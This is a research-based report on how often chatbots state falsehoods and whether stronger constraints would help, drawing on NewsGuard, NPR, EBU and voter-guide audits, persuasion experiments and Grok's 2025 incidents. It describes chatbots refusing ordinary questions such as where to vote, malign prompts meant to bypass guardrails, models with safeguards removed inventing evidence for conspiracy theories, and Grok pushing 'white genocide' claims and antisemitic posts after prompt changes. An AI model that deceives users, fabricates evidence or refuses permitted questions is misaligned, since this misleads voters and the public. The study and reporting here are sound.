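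This line of argument depends on the claim that few people believe chatbots' falsehoods or pass them on, or at least that people end up believing no more falsehoods than they would have anyway. It would be refuted if people who used chatbots ended up with more false beliefs than similar people who used the sources chatbots replace, and if this happened to ordinary users as well as to those already looking for misinformation. Experiments on belief can test the first condition, but testing the second requires evidence from everyday use.

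### Who decides what is true

The free-speech objection would stand even if the critics were right about belief. To stop a chatbot from stating falsehoods on a disputed subject, somebody must decide which statements are true, and that person may be mistaken or have political or commercial motives. Like a chatbot's own errors, a bad constraint is dangerous because of its reach. It affects every conversation on the subject, and users cannot see what the chatbot has left out.

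The Future of Free Speech, a think tank at Vanderbilt University, assessed the policies of six chatbots in *Freedom of Expression in Generative AI* (February 2024). Its benchmark was two articles of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights. Article 19 covers the freedom to seek and share information and ideas, and Article 20(2) bans certain kinds of incitement to hatred. The think tank acknowledges that the covenant does not bind private companies directly. It found that the companies' policies on misinformation, disinformation and hate speech fell short of the benchmark.

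It also gave the chatbots controversial prompts. According to an extract in The Volokh Conspiracy's *Freedom of Expression in Generative AI*, most chatbots refused to generate text for more than 40% of the prompts, and they would often argue one side of a question but not the other. The think tank described its evidence of one-sidedness as anecdotal. Refusing to write an argument is also less serious than refusing to answer a factual question, since the user can still write the argument.

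The Future of Free Speech (2025) repeated the exercise on a larger scale, giving each of eight models 64 lawful but controversial prompts, and found that refusals had fallen. Grok 4 ranked first for its "free-speech culture", and two Chinese models, from Alibaba and DeepSeek, came last. The think tank still considered the companies' usage policies vague and their training opaque, and warned that chatbots could become "algorithmic gatekeepers of public discourse". But it calls safeguards natural and necessary, and asks only that they be clearly defined and proportionate. Its ranking does not measure accuracy, and Grok, which ranked first, named the wrong hero at Bondi Beach.

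The most striking recent evidence for this side comes from a study by the Oversight Board, a quasi-independent body Meta set up to review its content decisions. *AI chatbots at risk of fueling government restrictions on online speech* (Tang, 2026) reports that the board gave ten models seven kinds of request for political criticism. Claude would write a pamphlet against Donald Trump or King Charles, but declined to write one against the king of Thailand, the Saudi crown prince or China's leader. Across the models, a user in Australia was much more likely to get criticism of governments that permit it than of governments that punish it.

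If a company had chosen this pattern, its constraint would clearly have extended censorship into free countries. The board could not tell whether any company had done so. Companies might have weighed their legal risks, or the models might have picked up the bias from their training data.

The second possibility leads to the best reply to the free-speech objection, which is that a chatbot left alone is not neutral either. Tang also describes a study in *Nature* by researchers at American universities. When asked in English whether China is a democracy, ChatGPT said that it is generally not considered one, but in Chinese it said that the answer depends on how you define democracy. The researchers found no evidence that governments had deliberately tried to influence chatbots. State-controlled media had shaped the Chinese text the model learned from, and this was enough to affect its answers.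 So if a company declines to decide what is true, whoever published the most text partly decides it instead.

Some constraints, such as making a chatbot cite its sources or admit uncertainty, don't require a company to decide what is true. When Ahmed and his colleagues at the Brennan Center, a policy institute in New York, repeated their tests in October 2026, ChatGPT answered requests for pictures of election fraud with cartoons. The user could still make the political point, but did not get a picture that could pass for evidence. Ahmed also wants companies to add election disinformation to their lists of forbidden uses, but a free-speech advocate would ask who gets to define it.

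Most free-speech advocates could accept that companies were able to impose stronger constraints and that these would have prevented some falsehoods, but they deny that this means companies should have imposed them. Refuting them would require finding a constraint that reduced false answers on politically disputed subjects while the chatbot still answered lawful questions and treated rival sides alike.

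### Musk's case for fewer restrictions

Musk's complaint about "politically correct" chatbots goes further than the free-speech objection because it implies that the constraints themselves cause falsehoods. In its strongest form, the argument is that a model trained to avoid offence will sometimes give an acceptable answer instead of an accurate one, and that a model rewarded for accuracy alone should state fewer falsehoods. Evidence that human raters prefer answers matching their existing beliefs gives some support to the first of these claims.

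This argument denies that the constraints critics want would have prevented falsehoods. It is also easy to test, because it fails if models with fewer restrictions are no more accurate than their rivals, including on subjects where the truth might offend someone. Grok's record, including its failures, is part of the evidence.

Bailey and Schneider reply that a claim to know the truth needs a justification that other people can inspect, and that a model made of billions of numbers cannot provide one. They note that when Musk described his planned "TruthGPT" in an interview, the broadcaster Tucker Carlson immediately suggested it as the Republican Party's search engine. A "truth-seeking" chatbot still has an owner who decides what counts as truth-seeking, so Musk's proposal changes who holds the power that free-speech advocates fear. A government can also hold that power, as the US order against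 "woke AI" illustrates.

### Refusals and false answers

In everyday use, the complaint is that cautious chatbots refuse legitimate questions. Some models still declined to answer questions about voting in 2026, according to Bode and Groome. A guardrail that blocks the whole subject as dangerous doesn't help someone who wants to know where to vote.

One objection is that false answers increased as chatbots became less cautious. NewsGuard tests ten chatbots by prompting them with false claims from the news. The Decoder reported that between August 2024 and August 2025, the chatbots' refusal rate fell from 31% to zero, while the rate at which they repeated false claims rose from 18% to 35%. If all the remaining answers debunked the claims, debunkings rose too, from 51% to 65%, so the end of refusals produced more good answers as well as more bad ones. But among the prompts the chatbots answered,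 the false share still rose, from about 26% to 35%.

Axios' *Popular chatbots amplify misinformation* (2025) attributes both the chatbots' improvements and their new errors to the combination of greater willingness to answer and web search, which they gained in the same period. Greater willingness to answer may therefore not explain the errors alone.

There is also evidence that chatbots can answer questions about a false claim without endorsing it. In the Brennan Center's tests between February and August 2026, six chatbots consistently declined to endorse false claims about elections, even when the researchers pressed them. They did make smaller mistakes. For example, Claude correctly explained why one bribed election worker could not rig an election, but added that officials count ballots only when party observers are present, which no state requires. Refusing to answer would have avoided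 that mistake, but would also have withheld the correct explanation.

### Where the views part

1. **How often chatbots state falsehoods.** Critics say that errors are common in ordinary use. Their opponents point to tests in which chatbots reject well-known falsehoods.
2. **What causes the falsehoods.** Walsh and others blame companies that raced to release chatbots with too few constraints. Musk blames constraints that reward acceptable answers. Marcus also blames the technology itself, which no guardrail would fully repair.
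3. **Whether chatbots leave people believing more falsehoods.** Marcus expects a cheaper supply to mislead more people. Simon, Altay and Mercier expect it to compete for the attention of people who already want it.
4. **Who is responsible.** The candidates are the companies, the users, the propagandists, the politicians who lie and the platforms that distribute what they say.
5. **Whether a constraint can reduce falsehoods at an acceptable cost.** Free-speech advocates expect refusals and bias. The Brennan Center's results suggest that a chatbot can sometimes correct a false claim and still be useful.
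6. **Who should set the constraints.** Walsh and the Pope want governments involved. The Future of Free Speech wants narrow, published rules from companies and governments alike, and Musk's answer was to build his own chatbot.

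## How often chatbots state falsehoods

Nearly all the evidence on how often chatbots state falsehoods comes from audits, in which outsiders ask a chatbot a fixed set of questions and grade the answers. These audits have reported error rates from under 3% to more than 50%. Chatbots differ in quality, but much of that variation comes from what the testers asked and counted as an error.

### False claims from the news

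NewsGuard has audited the leading chatbots regularly since 2024. Its analysts pick ten false claims that are spreading online and put each one to every chatbot in three wordings, which makes 30 prompts per chatbot. In NewsGuard's *AI False Claims Monitor*, an "innocent" prompt asks about the claim neutrally, a "leading" prompt assumes the claim is true and asks for more details, and a "malign" prompt is written to elicit misinformation, sometimes with instructions for bypassing the chatbot's guardrails. The analysts grade each response as a debunking, a non-response or misinformation. A response that repeats the claim with only a caveat urging caution counts as misinformation.

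NewsGuard's *AI False Information Rate Nearly Doubles in One Year* (2025) reports that chatbots repeated false claims in response to 18% of prompts in August 2024 and 35% a year later. The chatbots declined 31 of every 100 prompts in the first audit and none in the second, so the false share of the answers they gave rose less, from 26% (18 of 69) to 35%, or by about a third.

Both calculations are valid. Someone who wants to know how far to trust an answer should compare 26% with 35%, a rise of about a third. Someone who wants to know how many falsehoods the chatbots produce for a given number of questions should compare 18% with 35%, nearly a doubling, because a refusal contains no false claim. NewsGuard (2025) also gives a broader "fail rate" for the same two audits, which counts refusals as failures. That rate fell from 49% to 35%, a drop of more than a quarter.

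The old refusals may have prevented many errors. If nothing else had changed between the two audits, the 31 refusals would have become 17 false answers and 14 debunkings. The chatbots would then have been wrong on 55% of the prompts they used to decline, compared with 26% of the rest, which would mean they had been declining the prompts they handled worst. This is only an illustration, because NewsGuard used different claims in the two audits and the companies changed their models in between.

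Which month is chosen matters at least as much as how refusals are treated. NewsGuard also published full results for June and July 2025, when it tested eleven chatbots instead of ten.

| Audit | Repeated the claim | Declined | Debunked | False share of answers given |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| August 2024 | 18% | 31% | 51% | 26% |
| June 2025 | 28% | 12% | 60% | 32% |
| July 2025 | 20% | 5% | 75% | 21% |
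| August 2025 | 35% | 0% | 65% | 35% |

According to the figures in NewsGuard's *July 2025 — AI False Claim Monitor* (2025), chatbots were wrong less often when they answered that month than in August 2024. If NewsGuard had published its anniversary comparison a month earlier, it might have suggested that chatbots were improving.

Such swings are expected when each audit uses ten claims, because one claim that several chatbots get wrong shifts the overall rate. *AI False Claims Monitor* (Talbot and Olson, 2025) describes one such claim from June 2025, that a Chinese cargo plane had secretly carried military aid to Iran. When asked whether flight data showed this, six of the eleven chatbots said it did. Two established news outlets, including The Telegraph, had made the same mistake.

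NewsGuard's *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor* (2026) put the rate at just over 28% in January 2026. NewsGuard tested the same eleven chatbots again in May, but the public summary of the May edition gives no rate. The published figures show no clear trend since the middle of 2025.

The rates for individual chatbots are even less reliable. NewsGuard first named the products in August 2025, and The Decoder lists Inflection's chatbot as the worst, at 57%, with ChatGPT at 40%, Gemini at 17% and Claude at 10%. Each chatbot was given 30 prompts, so Claude's 10% is three answers. Axios noted that Gemini's rate had more than doubled in a year, but it rose only from two answers to five. Perplexity's decline is harder to attribute to chance, because it went from debunking every claim to repeating 14 of 30.

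### How the wording and the choice of claims move the rate

NewsGuard usually publishes one figure that combines the results for neutral, leading and malign prompts. Blachez (2026), in *Mistral's Le Chat, Europe's Leading Artificial Intelligence Chatbot, Repeats Falsehoods*, gives separate results for Le Chat, a chatbot from the French company Mistral. The audit tested it on ten false claims about the war in Iran that Russian, Chinese or Iranian state-aligned outlets had spread. In English, Le Chat repeated one of the ten claims when the prompt was neutral, six when it was leading and eight when it was malign. The combined figure is 15 false answers out of 30, or 50%.

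Le Chat's 50% rate depends on using neutral, leading and malign prompts equally often. The same chatbot would have a rate of 35% without the malign prompts, 22% if eight prompts in ten were neutral, one leading and one malign, and 10% with neutral prompts alone. Nobody has published the real mix of questions people ask it.

The malign prompts also differ from the other two in testing whether a chatbot will help its user mislead other people. When NewsGuard asked Le Chat for a breaking news story about Iran shooting down an American F-15 near Kuwait, the chatbot wrote a convincing one, although Kuwait's air defences had shot the plane down by mistake. Somebody who orders such a story already knows what they want it to say, so the chatbot has not misled them. The relevant constraint is a refusal to write the story, since better accuracy on sincere questions would not necessarily prevent such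 stories.

NewsGuard's *Frequently Asked Questions About Our Methodology* responds to the complaint that such prompts are designed to provoke falsehoods. It calls this "a feature, not a bug", because some people use chatbots to confirm what they already believe, and propagandists use them to produce text in bulk. The Bondi Beach case supports the first point, since at least one user had said that Crabtree was the hero before asking Grok about him. These uses are a good reason to test all three wordings, but they do not justify giving each wording equal weight and presenting the average as how often chatbots spread falsehoods.

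The rate also depends on which claims are tested. In an earlier 2024 audit, NewsGuard tested ten companies' chatbots on 19 Russian disinformation narratives, again using three wordings for each. The chatbots repeated the narratives in 31.75% of 570 responses, according to a summary published by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre. That was well above the 18% NewsGuard found on a broader set of claims that August. But Russian propaganda does not always produce the highest rates. NewsGuard's *May 2025 — AI Misinformation Monitor of Leading AI Chatbots* (2025) used claims from the Pravda network, a large group of pro-Kremlin websites, and the chatbots failed on 24% of the prompts, counting refusals as failures. In June, when the claims came from breaking news, they failed on 40%.

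Full Fact's test in August 2026 also started from circulating false claims, including AI-generated images and stories about wars and royal disputes. Chatbots will fail more often on questions about known fakes than on questions about everyday topics such as the weather, so Full Fact's results do not show how often the same models are wrong in general.

Results also vary by language. Sadeghi, Labbe and colleagues (2025), in *AI Misinformation Monitor*, tested ten chatbots in seven languages:

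| Language | Fail rate |
|---|---|
| Russian | 55% |
| Chinese | 51% |
| Spanish | 48% |
| German | 43% |
| English | 43% |
| Italian | 39% |
| French | 34% |

These fail rates count a refusal to answer the same as repeating Kremlin propaganda, so the share of actual falsehoods must be lower wherever chatbots refused. The 21-point gap between Russian and French is still large. The chatbots did better in French and Italian than in English, although Le Chat did slightly worse in French than in English in the 2026 audit, by two answers out of 30.

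How often a chatbot states falsehoods can depend on its maker as well as on the language. NewsGuard's *August AI Risk Briefing* reports that Chinese chatbots failed to debunk false claims related to China 53% of the time.

### Chatbots compared with search engines

People who couldn't ask a chatbot would look somewhere else, often in a search engine, so a chatbot's error rate alone doesn't show whether the public would be better off without chatbots. If search misled people more often, even a fairly unreliable chatbot would be an improvement. Simon, Altay and Mercier's argument requires this comparison, although the comparison covers only what people are shown, not what they go on to believe.

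In July 2026, NPR and NewsGuard put the same 30 questions to six chatbots, all with web access, and four search engines. The questions covered 15 false narratives that China, Iran or Russia had spread. For each narrative, one question was neutral, such as whether an event had happened, and the other assumed that it had. The test used no malign prompts. When asked why Ukraine had bombed a historic monastery that Russia had in fact shelled, every chatbot challenged the premise.

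According to Huo, NPR counted an answer as a debunking only if it corrected the falsehood at the start, analysed the premise or its sources accurately somewhere in the body, and reached the right conclusion. NPR classed an answer that did none of these as a complete failure, and anything in between as "muddled". On average the chatbots debunked about three quarters of the narratives. The rate in NewsGuard's August 2025 audit was 65%, but that audit included malign prompts and NPR's did not, so the difference does not establish that chatbots improved.

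When NPR compared chatbots with search engines, it counted a failure only if the false narrative went entirely unchallenged. A search engine failed if the only relevant results on its first page repeated the falsehood uncritically. The chatbots failed less often by this measure.

The standard was generous to search engines, which passed if they returned one sound link among several false ones, even though a hurried reader might have clicked on a false one. It was also generous to chatbots, because muddled answers did not count against them. When asked whether thousands of Ukrainian soldiers had stayed illegally in France after medical treatment, Meta AI attributed the story to a French magazine that had never published it. It did not say until the sixth paragraph that it could find no official confirmation. Morgan Wack, who studies digital political persuasion at the University of Zurich,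 told NPR that a caveat is better than none but doubted that one so far down does much good.

The search engines' AI summaries did worse than either chatbots or ordinary search results. Overall, they still debunked most of the narratives, but Google's usually succeeded while Microsoft Bing's usually failed. Unlike chatbot answers, these summaries reach people who never asked for one. Google's appeared for all but three of the questions, and its users cannot turn them off.

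A Google spokesperson objected to the method, saying that many of the "failed" responses gave useful context and links, and that the questions were "rare" and unlike normal use. The second objection is a good reason not to treat a quarter as the error rate for chatbots in general. It weakens the comparison between chatbots, summaries and search engines much less, since all of them faced the same questions. NPR's category of muddled answers already made some allowance for partly helpful responses. Readers can use links to check a false summary, but only if they first suspect it is wrong.

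The comparison's 30 questions also cover only 15 narratives, all in English, and NPR graded the gist of each answer without checking every sentence. An answer could therefore debunk the narrative and still contain a smaller falsehood, as Claude's answer to the Brennan Center did by claiming that officials count ballots only with party observers present. Companies also fixed some of the faults they heard about. Microsoft's search engine no longer produces a summary for the failed queries that NPR shared with Microsoft, so anyone who repeated those queries would find an improvement that might not extend to other queries.

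### False statements and faulty sourcing

Some of the most alarming figures combine false statements with other faults. The largest audit of this kind is *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), which the European Broadcasting Union (EBU) produced with the BBC. Twenty-two public broadcasters in 18 countries took 30 questions from their audiences, translated them where necessary and put them to the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. Broadcasters could also add their own questions, which brought the total to more than 3,000 answers. The main figures come from the 2,709 answers to the shared questions, which journalists rated for accuracy, sourcing, context, editorializing and the separation of opinion from fact.

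The journalists found at least one significant problem in 45% of the answers. Sourcing problems were the most common, at 31%, and included claims that the cited page did not support and answers with no sources. Significant accuracy problems affected 20% of answers, and missing context affected 14%. An answer could have more than one of these problems.

The 20% figure for accuracy issues is the relevant one for judging whether chatbots spread falsehoods. The difference between the overall rate of issues and the rate of accuracy issues is greatest for Gemini. It had a significant issue in 76% of its answers, about twice the rate of any rival, mainly because of its sourcing. All four chatbots had accuracy issues in 18% to 22% of their answers, so Gemini's answers were about as accurate as the others but much harder to check.

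Some of the errors were plain falsehoods. In late May 2025, several weeks after Pope Francis died, ChatGPT, Copilot and Gemini each named him as the current Pope, and Copilot gave the date of his death in the same answer. Other errors could be classed as problems of either accuracy or sourcing. When the BBC asked why refuse collectors in Birmingham were on strike, Perplexity gave two quotations that appeared in none of its cited sources and altered a third quotation. The information about the strike in these quotations may be true, but nobody said those words. Of the answers that quoted someone directly, 12% had significant problems with the quotation.

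The total here also depends on the questions. Excluding sourcing problems, the journalists found significant issues in 48% of the answers about whether Donald Trump was starting a trade war, and in 9% of those about how many countries would host the 2026 World Cup. The researchers also began each question by asking the chatbot to use the broadcaster's own sources where possible. Few people do that, and it may have encouraged chatbots to attribute claims to a broadcaster that had not made them. Broadcasters have a stake in the results, since they compete with chatbots for audiences and the same document includes a call for regulators to act.

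The answers date from May and June 2025 and came from models that the companies have since replaced. In the BBC's own tests, the share of answers with any significant issue fell from 51% in December 2024 to 37%, and the share with accuracy problems fell from 31% to 25%. The first round used paid versions of some chatbots and the second used free ones, so the comparison may understate the improvement.

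In *Measuring Google AI Overviews*, Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery (2026) of Washington University in St. Louis distinguished more carefully between whether a claim is supported by its cited source and whether it is true, though they studied the AI summaries above Google's search results rather than chatbots. They entered 55,393 trending searches over 40 days in March and April 2026 and got a summary for 13.7% of them. They used an AI model to break the summaries into 98,020 claims and compare each with the pages Google cited. Human annotators agreed with the model on 98 of 100 sampled verdicts.

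About one claim in nine, 11.0%, lacked support in the cited pages. These claims fall into quite different groups:

- No cited page mentioned 7.0% of the claims. One example was that tickets for the Coachella festival were available from a particular seller.
- A cited page contradicted 2.7%. For instance, a summary described Artemis II as orbiting the Moon, when its own source explained that the spacecraft would only loop around it.
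- The cited pages disagreed with one another about 1.4%.

Generally, only the contradicted claims are likely to be false, and even some of those were probably true when Google made them. Weather pages, for example, had often changed by the time the researchers saved them. The researchers also left out social media pages. If those pages supported every doubtful claim in the summaries that cited them, the unsupported share would fall to about 5.3%. The share of supported claims was above average for politics (94%) and health (95%).

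A claim can also be false even when the cited page supports it. A summary that took Edward Crabtree's name from the hoax article and cited that article would have passed this test. Although the rate of unsupported claims was low, the typical summary contained about a dozen claims, and 58% of the summaries had at least one that the cited pages did not support.

In a September 2026 NewsGuard audit of seven chatbots, 48.2% of 168 answers about elections cited at least one partisan site that resembled a local newspaper, and only one answer identified such a site as partisan, according to Novaknown's *Election Chatbots Cited Partisan News Sites* (2026). The audit dealt only with sources, so the 48.2% figure does not measure how many answers were false.

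### Wrong answers about voting

Answers to voting questions can usually be checked against public records. In *We asked AI chatbots to make voter guides*, published in The Washington Post in October 2026, Schaul and Duncan (2026) had six popular chatbots write guides to the midterm elections for addresses in every county in the United States, and analysed more than 3,000 of them. ChatGPT included a Senate race in Missouri that did not exist. For an address in Wyoming, Claude listed two people as Senate candidates who were running for state treasurer and superintendent of public instruction.

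Of every 100 guides, about 48 did not name the address's congressional district, 41 named the right one and 11 named the wrong one. The error rate among guides that named a district was therefore 22%. Leaving out the district is an omission, not a falsehood, but Wilkins (2026), in *ChatGPT Is Giving Voters Ludicrous Misinformation Right as the Midterms Hit*, described the omissions as "a nearly 48-percent error rate".

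ChatGPT, Google's AI Mode and Perplexity named the wrong district least often, but only because they usually named none. Giving no answer also made some products look more accurate in NewsGuard's audits. The 11% leaves out other mistakes, such as the invented Senate race, so the share of guides containing any falsehood would be higher. Schaul and Duncan do not give that share.

In another study, the consultancy Dewey Square Group tested seven AI products for the nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good, using the sort of questions voters ask about deadlines and procedures. McQue (2026) reported the results for NPR in *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters*. According to Bot Mutiny's *AI Chatbots Gave Wrong Voting Info and Candidate Lists Before Midterms* (2026), 13.9% of the answers about voting logistics in October were outdated or inaccurate, and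 5.9% contained an error that could mislead a voter, for example into missing a deadline. OpenAI and Anthropic disputed parts of the findings.

The smaller figure is the better guide to harm. Giving an old phone number for an election office is a nuisance, but giving a registration deadline that is too late, as Claude did for a district in Michigan, could keep someone from voting.

Claude repeated the fewest false claims in NewsGuard's August 2025 audit, but in October 2026 it gave wrong or outdated answers to one in three voting questions, compared with one in ten for ChatGPT. It was also one of the two worst chatbots at naming districts. The tests used different versions of Claude, but the tasks differed even more. A chatbot can recognize a well-known hoax because many people have written about it, yet fail to name the district a particular street is in. Good results on one kind of question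 are therefore weak evidence of accuracy on the other.

It is also unclear how many people saw such errors. Schaul and Duncan cite a survey in which two in five Americans said they had used AI to look up election information, five times the share in the Pew survey on the 2026 election. The wording probably explains part of the gap, since "AI" can include summaries in search results, while Pew asked about chatbots.

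### The rate in ordinary use

Every product in these audits stated some falsehoods, so the first of the charge's five claims is true. How often chatbots do this in ordinary use is unknown. People also ask them to correct spelling, plan meals and explain homework, and no audit described here took a random sample of users' requests. Tests of obscure facts don't show the rate either, because they measure how readily a model guesses.

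Suppose that 1% of questions concerned a false claim in the news, and that a chatbot was wrong on a quarter of those and on 2% of everything else. Its overall error rate would be a little over 2%. If the company halved the errors about the news, an audit like NPR's would show a large improvement, but the overall rate would barely change. These numbers are invented because nobody has published the real ones.

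The Washington University study came closest to ordinary use because it started from searches that were popular at the time. But half of those searches were about sport, and trending searches leave out the private and unusual questions whose answers people may depend on most. To measure how often chatbots state falsehoods, researchers would need a random sample of real conversations, which the companies hold, and a way to check the facts in them.

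## Whether missing constraints cause the falsehoods

Audits count a chatbot's errors but don't show what caused them. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of constraints directly in four experiments, in which 3,996 Americans discussed a conspiracy theory with a chatbot.

Each participant named a theory they were unsure about and rated their confidence in it from 0 to 100. The researchers kept only people whose rating fell between 25 and 75. They randomly assigned the chatbot to argue for or against the theory. Participants rated the theory again after sending the chatbot up to ten messages. Automated fact-checking classed 91% of the theories as false. Everyone who had heard the case for a theory received a correction before leaving, which on average more than reversed the effect.

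### Guardrails and a truth constraint

The first experiment used a version of OpenAI's GPT-4o with nearly all its safeguards removed. When it argued for a theory, belief rose by 13.6 points on average. The second used the standard GPT-4o, with OpenAI's safeguards in place, and belief rose by 11.9 points. That difference is small enough to be due to chance.

The guardrails made little difference because they rarely stopped the model from promoting the theory. The standard model tried to do so in 97% of conversations, the same share as the version without guardrails. One participant was initially 49% confident that the government spreads "chemtrails", chemicals supposedly released by aircraft, to control behaviour. After the standard GPT-4o supplied invented evidence, the participant was 99% confident. The correction lowered that to 10%.

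In the third experiment, the researchers gave the standard model a truth constraint, an instruction to use only accurate and truthful arguments. Belief rose only 4.6 points when the model promoted a theory, and its debunking remained about as effective as before.

| Version of GPT-4o | Belief after promotion | Belief after debunking | False claims when promoting | False claims when debunking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
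| Safeguards removed | +13.6 | −12.1 | 26.5% | 11.8% |
| Standard | +11.9 | −12.9 | 22.8% | 4.5% |
| Standard with truth constraint | +4.6 | −11.0 | 5.9% | 4.0% |

The researchers measured the shares of false claims by having another AI model with web access score each checkable claim from 0 to 100 for accuracy, and they counted scores below 40 as false. The guardrails do seem to have improved accuracy in one respect, since the standard model made far fewer false claims when debunking than the version without them.

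Some of the improvement under the truth constraint came from the 14.8% of conversations in which the model did not argue for the theory. In many of these, it started setting out accurate facts and ended up arguing against the theory, and belief fell by an average of 14.4 points. The constraint also made the model less persuasive when it did argue for the theory, with belief rising only 64% as much as with the standard model.

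The comparison may overstate the effect of merely leaving out a truth constraint, which is the charge against the companies. In the first two experiments, the researchers told GPT-4o that it could invent evidence. In the third, they withdrew that permission and added the truth constraint. No experiment tested the model with neither instruction, which is how most people would use it. The results therefore show the difference between permitting a model to lie and ordering it to be truthful. The researchers also recruited the third experiment's participants separately, and they were about eleven years younger on average, although Costello and colleagues found no reliable link between age and how far people's beliefs moved.

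Even so, a short instruction cut the share of false claims by about three quarters. To follow it, GPT-4o must have had some way to tell which claims were likely to be true. At least for conspiracy theories that people have written about at length, this counts against the strongest version of Marcus's argument, that language models cannot check the truth of what they produce.

### True statements that mislead

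The truth constraint did not fully stop the model from raising belief in false theories. In all three experiments, most of the claims it made when promoting a theory were accurate. Costello and colleagues found that the quarter of promoting conversations whose claims were most accurate still raised belief by 10.7 points in the first experiment, 11.5 in the second and 5.1 in the third.

Paltering is the use of true statements to create a false impression. For example, a chatbot promoting the chemtrails theory could accurately describe cloud seeding and past secret government experiments, then leave the reader to connect them. Every sentence would pass a fact-check, so a constraint that prevented this would have to apply to the conclusion as well as the individual claims. Somebody would then have to decide which conclusions are false, and free-speech advocates worry about giving anyone that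 power.

Participants also liked the misleading chatbot better. In the first experiment, they rated its arguments 4.11 out of 5, compared with 3.84 for the debunking chatbot, and said it told them more that was new to them. They found it less adversarial and no more biased. The second experiment produced the same pattern. One likely reason is that the participants had picked theories they half believed, so a debunking chatbot had to challenge them. If a company trained its model on ratings like these, it could reward the less accurate answers.

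### Four models with the same instructions

The fourth experiment compared leading models from four companies in early 2026, each with its default safety settings. The researchers again gave the models permission to invent evidence.

| Model | Tried to promote the theory | Change in belief | False claims when promoting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97% | +23.2 | 40.7% |
| Grok 4 | 94% | +20.9 | 82.1% |
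| Gemini 3 Pro | 88% | +16.1 | 88.6% |
| GPT-5.2 | 21% | −14.0 | 3.6% |

When told to promote a theory, GPT-5.2 argued against it in 62.5% of conversations and explicitly refused in another 15.6%. Participants who talked to GPT-5.2 ended up believing the theory less. Claude raised belief at least as much as Grok and Gemini did, even though the share of its claims that were false was about half of theirs. This is another sign that persuasion does not depend mainly on false statements.

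OpenAI released a capable model that usually would not promote conspiracy theories while three of its rivals sold models that would, which is the best evidence that the companies could have done more. Costello and colleagues conclude that such a constraint is possible but that companies have to design it deliberately. But their experiment cannot show what OpenAI did differently, and it did not measure whether GPT-5.2 also refuses legitimate requests, such as writing a conspiracy theorist's dialogue for a novel.

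These results are also hard to apply to ordinary use. The participants were all undecided, so committed believers and firm sceptics might react differently. More importantly, someone other than the person asking the questions had ordered the falsehood, as when a company or propagandist sets up a chatbot to mislead the public. Most people who get a wrong answer from ChatGPT or Gemini are not in that position.

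### When accuracy competes with persuasion

Chatbots' accuracy can fall even when nobody asks them for falsehoods. In *The levers of political persuasion with conversational artificial intelligence* (*Science*, 2025), Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues had 76,977 UK adults discuss political issues with chatbots that were trying to persuade them. An AI model with web search assessed 466,769 of the chatbots' factual claims and rated 81% as more accurate than not. On a sample of claims, its ratings agreed closely with those of professional fact-checkers.

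The researchers tried eight persuasion strategies, including storytelling and appeals to moral values. The most persuasive was an instruction to present a lot of high-quality facts and evidence, but it also made the chatbots less accurate. With this instruction, 62% of the claims from the March 2025 version of GPT-4o were accurate, compared with 78% under the other strategies. The model also made more than 25 checkable claims per conversation, compared with fewer than ten otherwise, and may have run short of true claims that supported its side.

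Training for persuasion had a similar but smaller effect. Hackenburg and colleagues trained a second model to predict which of several draft replies would change a person's mind most, then had the chatbot send that reply. In open models, which anyone can download and modify, this raised persuasion by 2.3 percentage points and lowered the share of accurate claims by 2.2 points.

Accuracy dropped much more between two versions of GPT-4o that OpenAI itself had released. The March 2025 version was 3.5 points more persuasive than the August 2024 version, but its share of accurate claims was about 12.5 points lower. The researchers believe the two were about the same size and differed in their post-training. If so, OpenAI's own choices made the model less accurate in political arguments, though OpenAI may not have been aiming for persuasion. The result does not show that the model became less accurate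 at answering ordinary questions.

With the most persuasive combination of model, training and instructions, a chatbot made about 22 checkable claims per conversation, of which 30% were inaccurate. The averages across all combinations were 5.6 claims and 16%. By those figures, the most persuasive chatbot would make nearly seven inaccurate claims per conversation, compared with about one in an average conversation.

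The inaccurate claims seem to have been a side effect of persuasion and not its cause. When the researchers told one model to use fabricated information, it made more inaccurate claims but was no more persuasive. Costello and colleagues, by contrast, found that a chatbot was less persuasive when it had to be truthful. The subject matter probably explains the difference. A debate about tax has good true arguments on both sides, so a chatbot can persuade without false ones, but there are fewer true arguments for a false conspiracy theory.

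Hackenburg and colleagues' results support critics who say companies give models the wrong goals. A company that trains a model to persuade people, or to keep them engaged, may unintentionally make it produce more falsehoods. A truth constraint might offset this, but the company could also stop rewarding persuasion.

### Grok's instructions in May and July 2025

Grok provides the clearest evidence from a product in public use, because its maker changed its instructions twice in 2025 and its answers changed within hours.

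On 14 May, somebody altered the system prompt for Grok's replies on X. The company's statement, quoted in 404 Media's *Why Did Grok Start Talking About ‘White Genocide’?* (2025), called this an "unauthorized modification" that directed Grok to give a specific response on a political topic. For several hours, Grok inserted comments about "white genocide" in South Africa, a far-right conspiracy theory, into answers to unrelated questions. People who had asked about a baseball player's statistics or a picture of a dog received paragraphs about the killing of white farmers.

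The next day, Grok cast doubt on the established figure of six million Jews killed in the Holocaust, according to The Decoder's *xAI reverses Grok's prompt changes after racist responses* (2025). xAI did not say whether the same prompt change was responsible. The company restored the earlier prompt, and by 21 May Grok was answering questions on both subjects from mainstream academic sources. The instruction very probably caused the false answers about South Africa, since they began after xAI's prompt changed and stopped after the company changed it back.

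xAI promised to publish its system prompts, review changes more strictly and monitor Grok around the clock. Less than eight weeks later, on 8 July, Grok posted antisemitic comments and called itself "MechaHitler". The company explained that an update the night before had accidentally brought back a set of old instructions, which remained live for 16 hours, according to Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'*.

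xAI's engineers looked for the cause by running experiments that included removing parts of the instructions. Willison (2025), a software developer who writes about language models, reproduces their findings. They blamed three lines. One told Grok not to be afraid of offending "people who are politically correct", another told it to reflect the tone and context of the post it was answering, and the third told it to reply like a human and be engaging. The company said that these lines led Grok to put engagement ahead of its core values and to reinforce whatever leanings a user had already shown, including hate speech.

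This explanation is plausible, but outsiders cannot fully check it. Willison points out that the line about political correctness was not in any system prompt that xAI had previously published. xAI had also recently given Grok other instructions, which it published but did not blame, and it is less embarrassing for a company to blame old code than an instruction it had just chosen. *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?* (Czopek, 2025) reports that one of these instructions told Grok not to avoid "politically incorrect" claims. Another told it to assume that subjective viewpoints from the media are biased, according to Fortune (2025).

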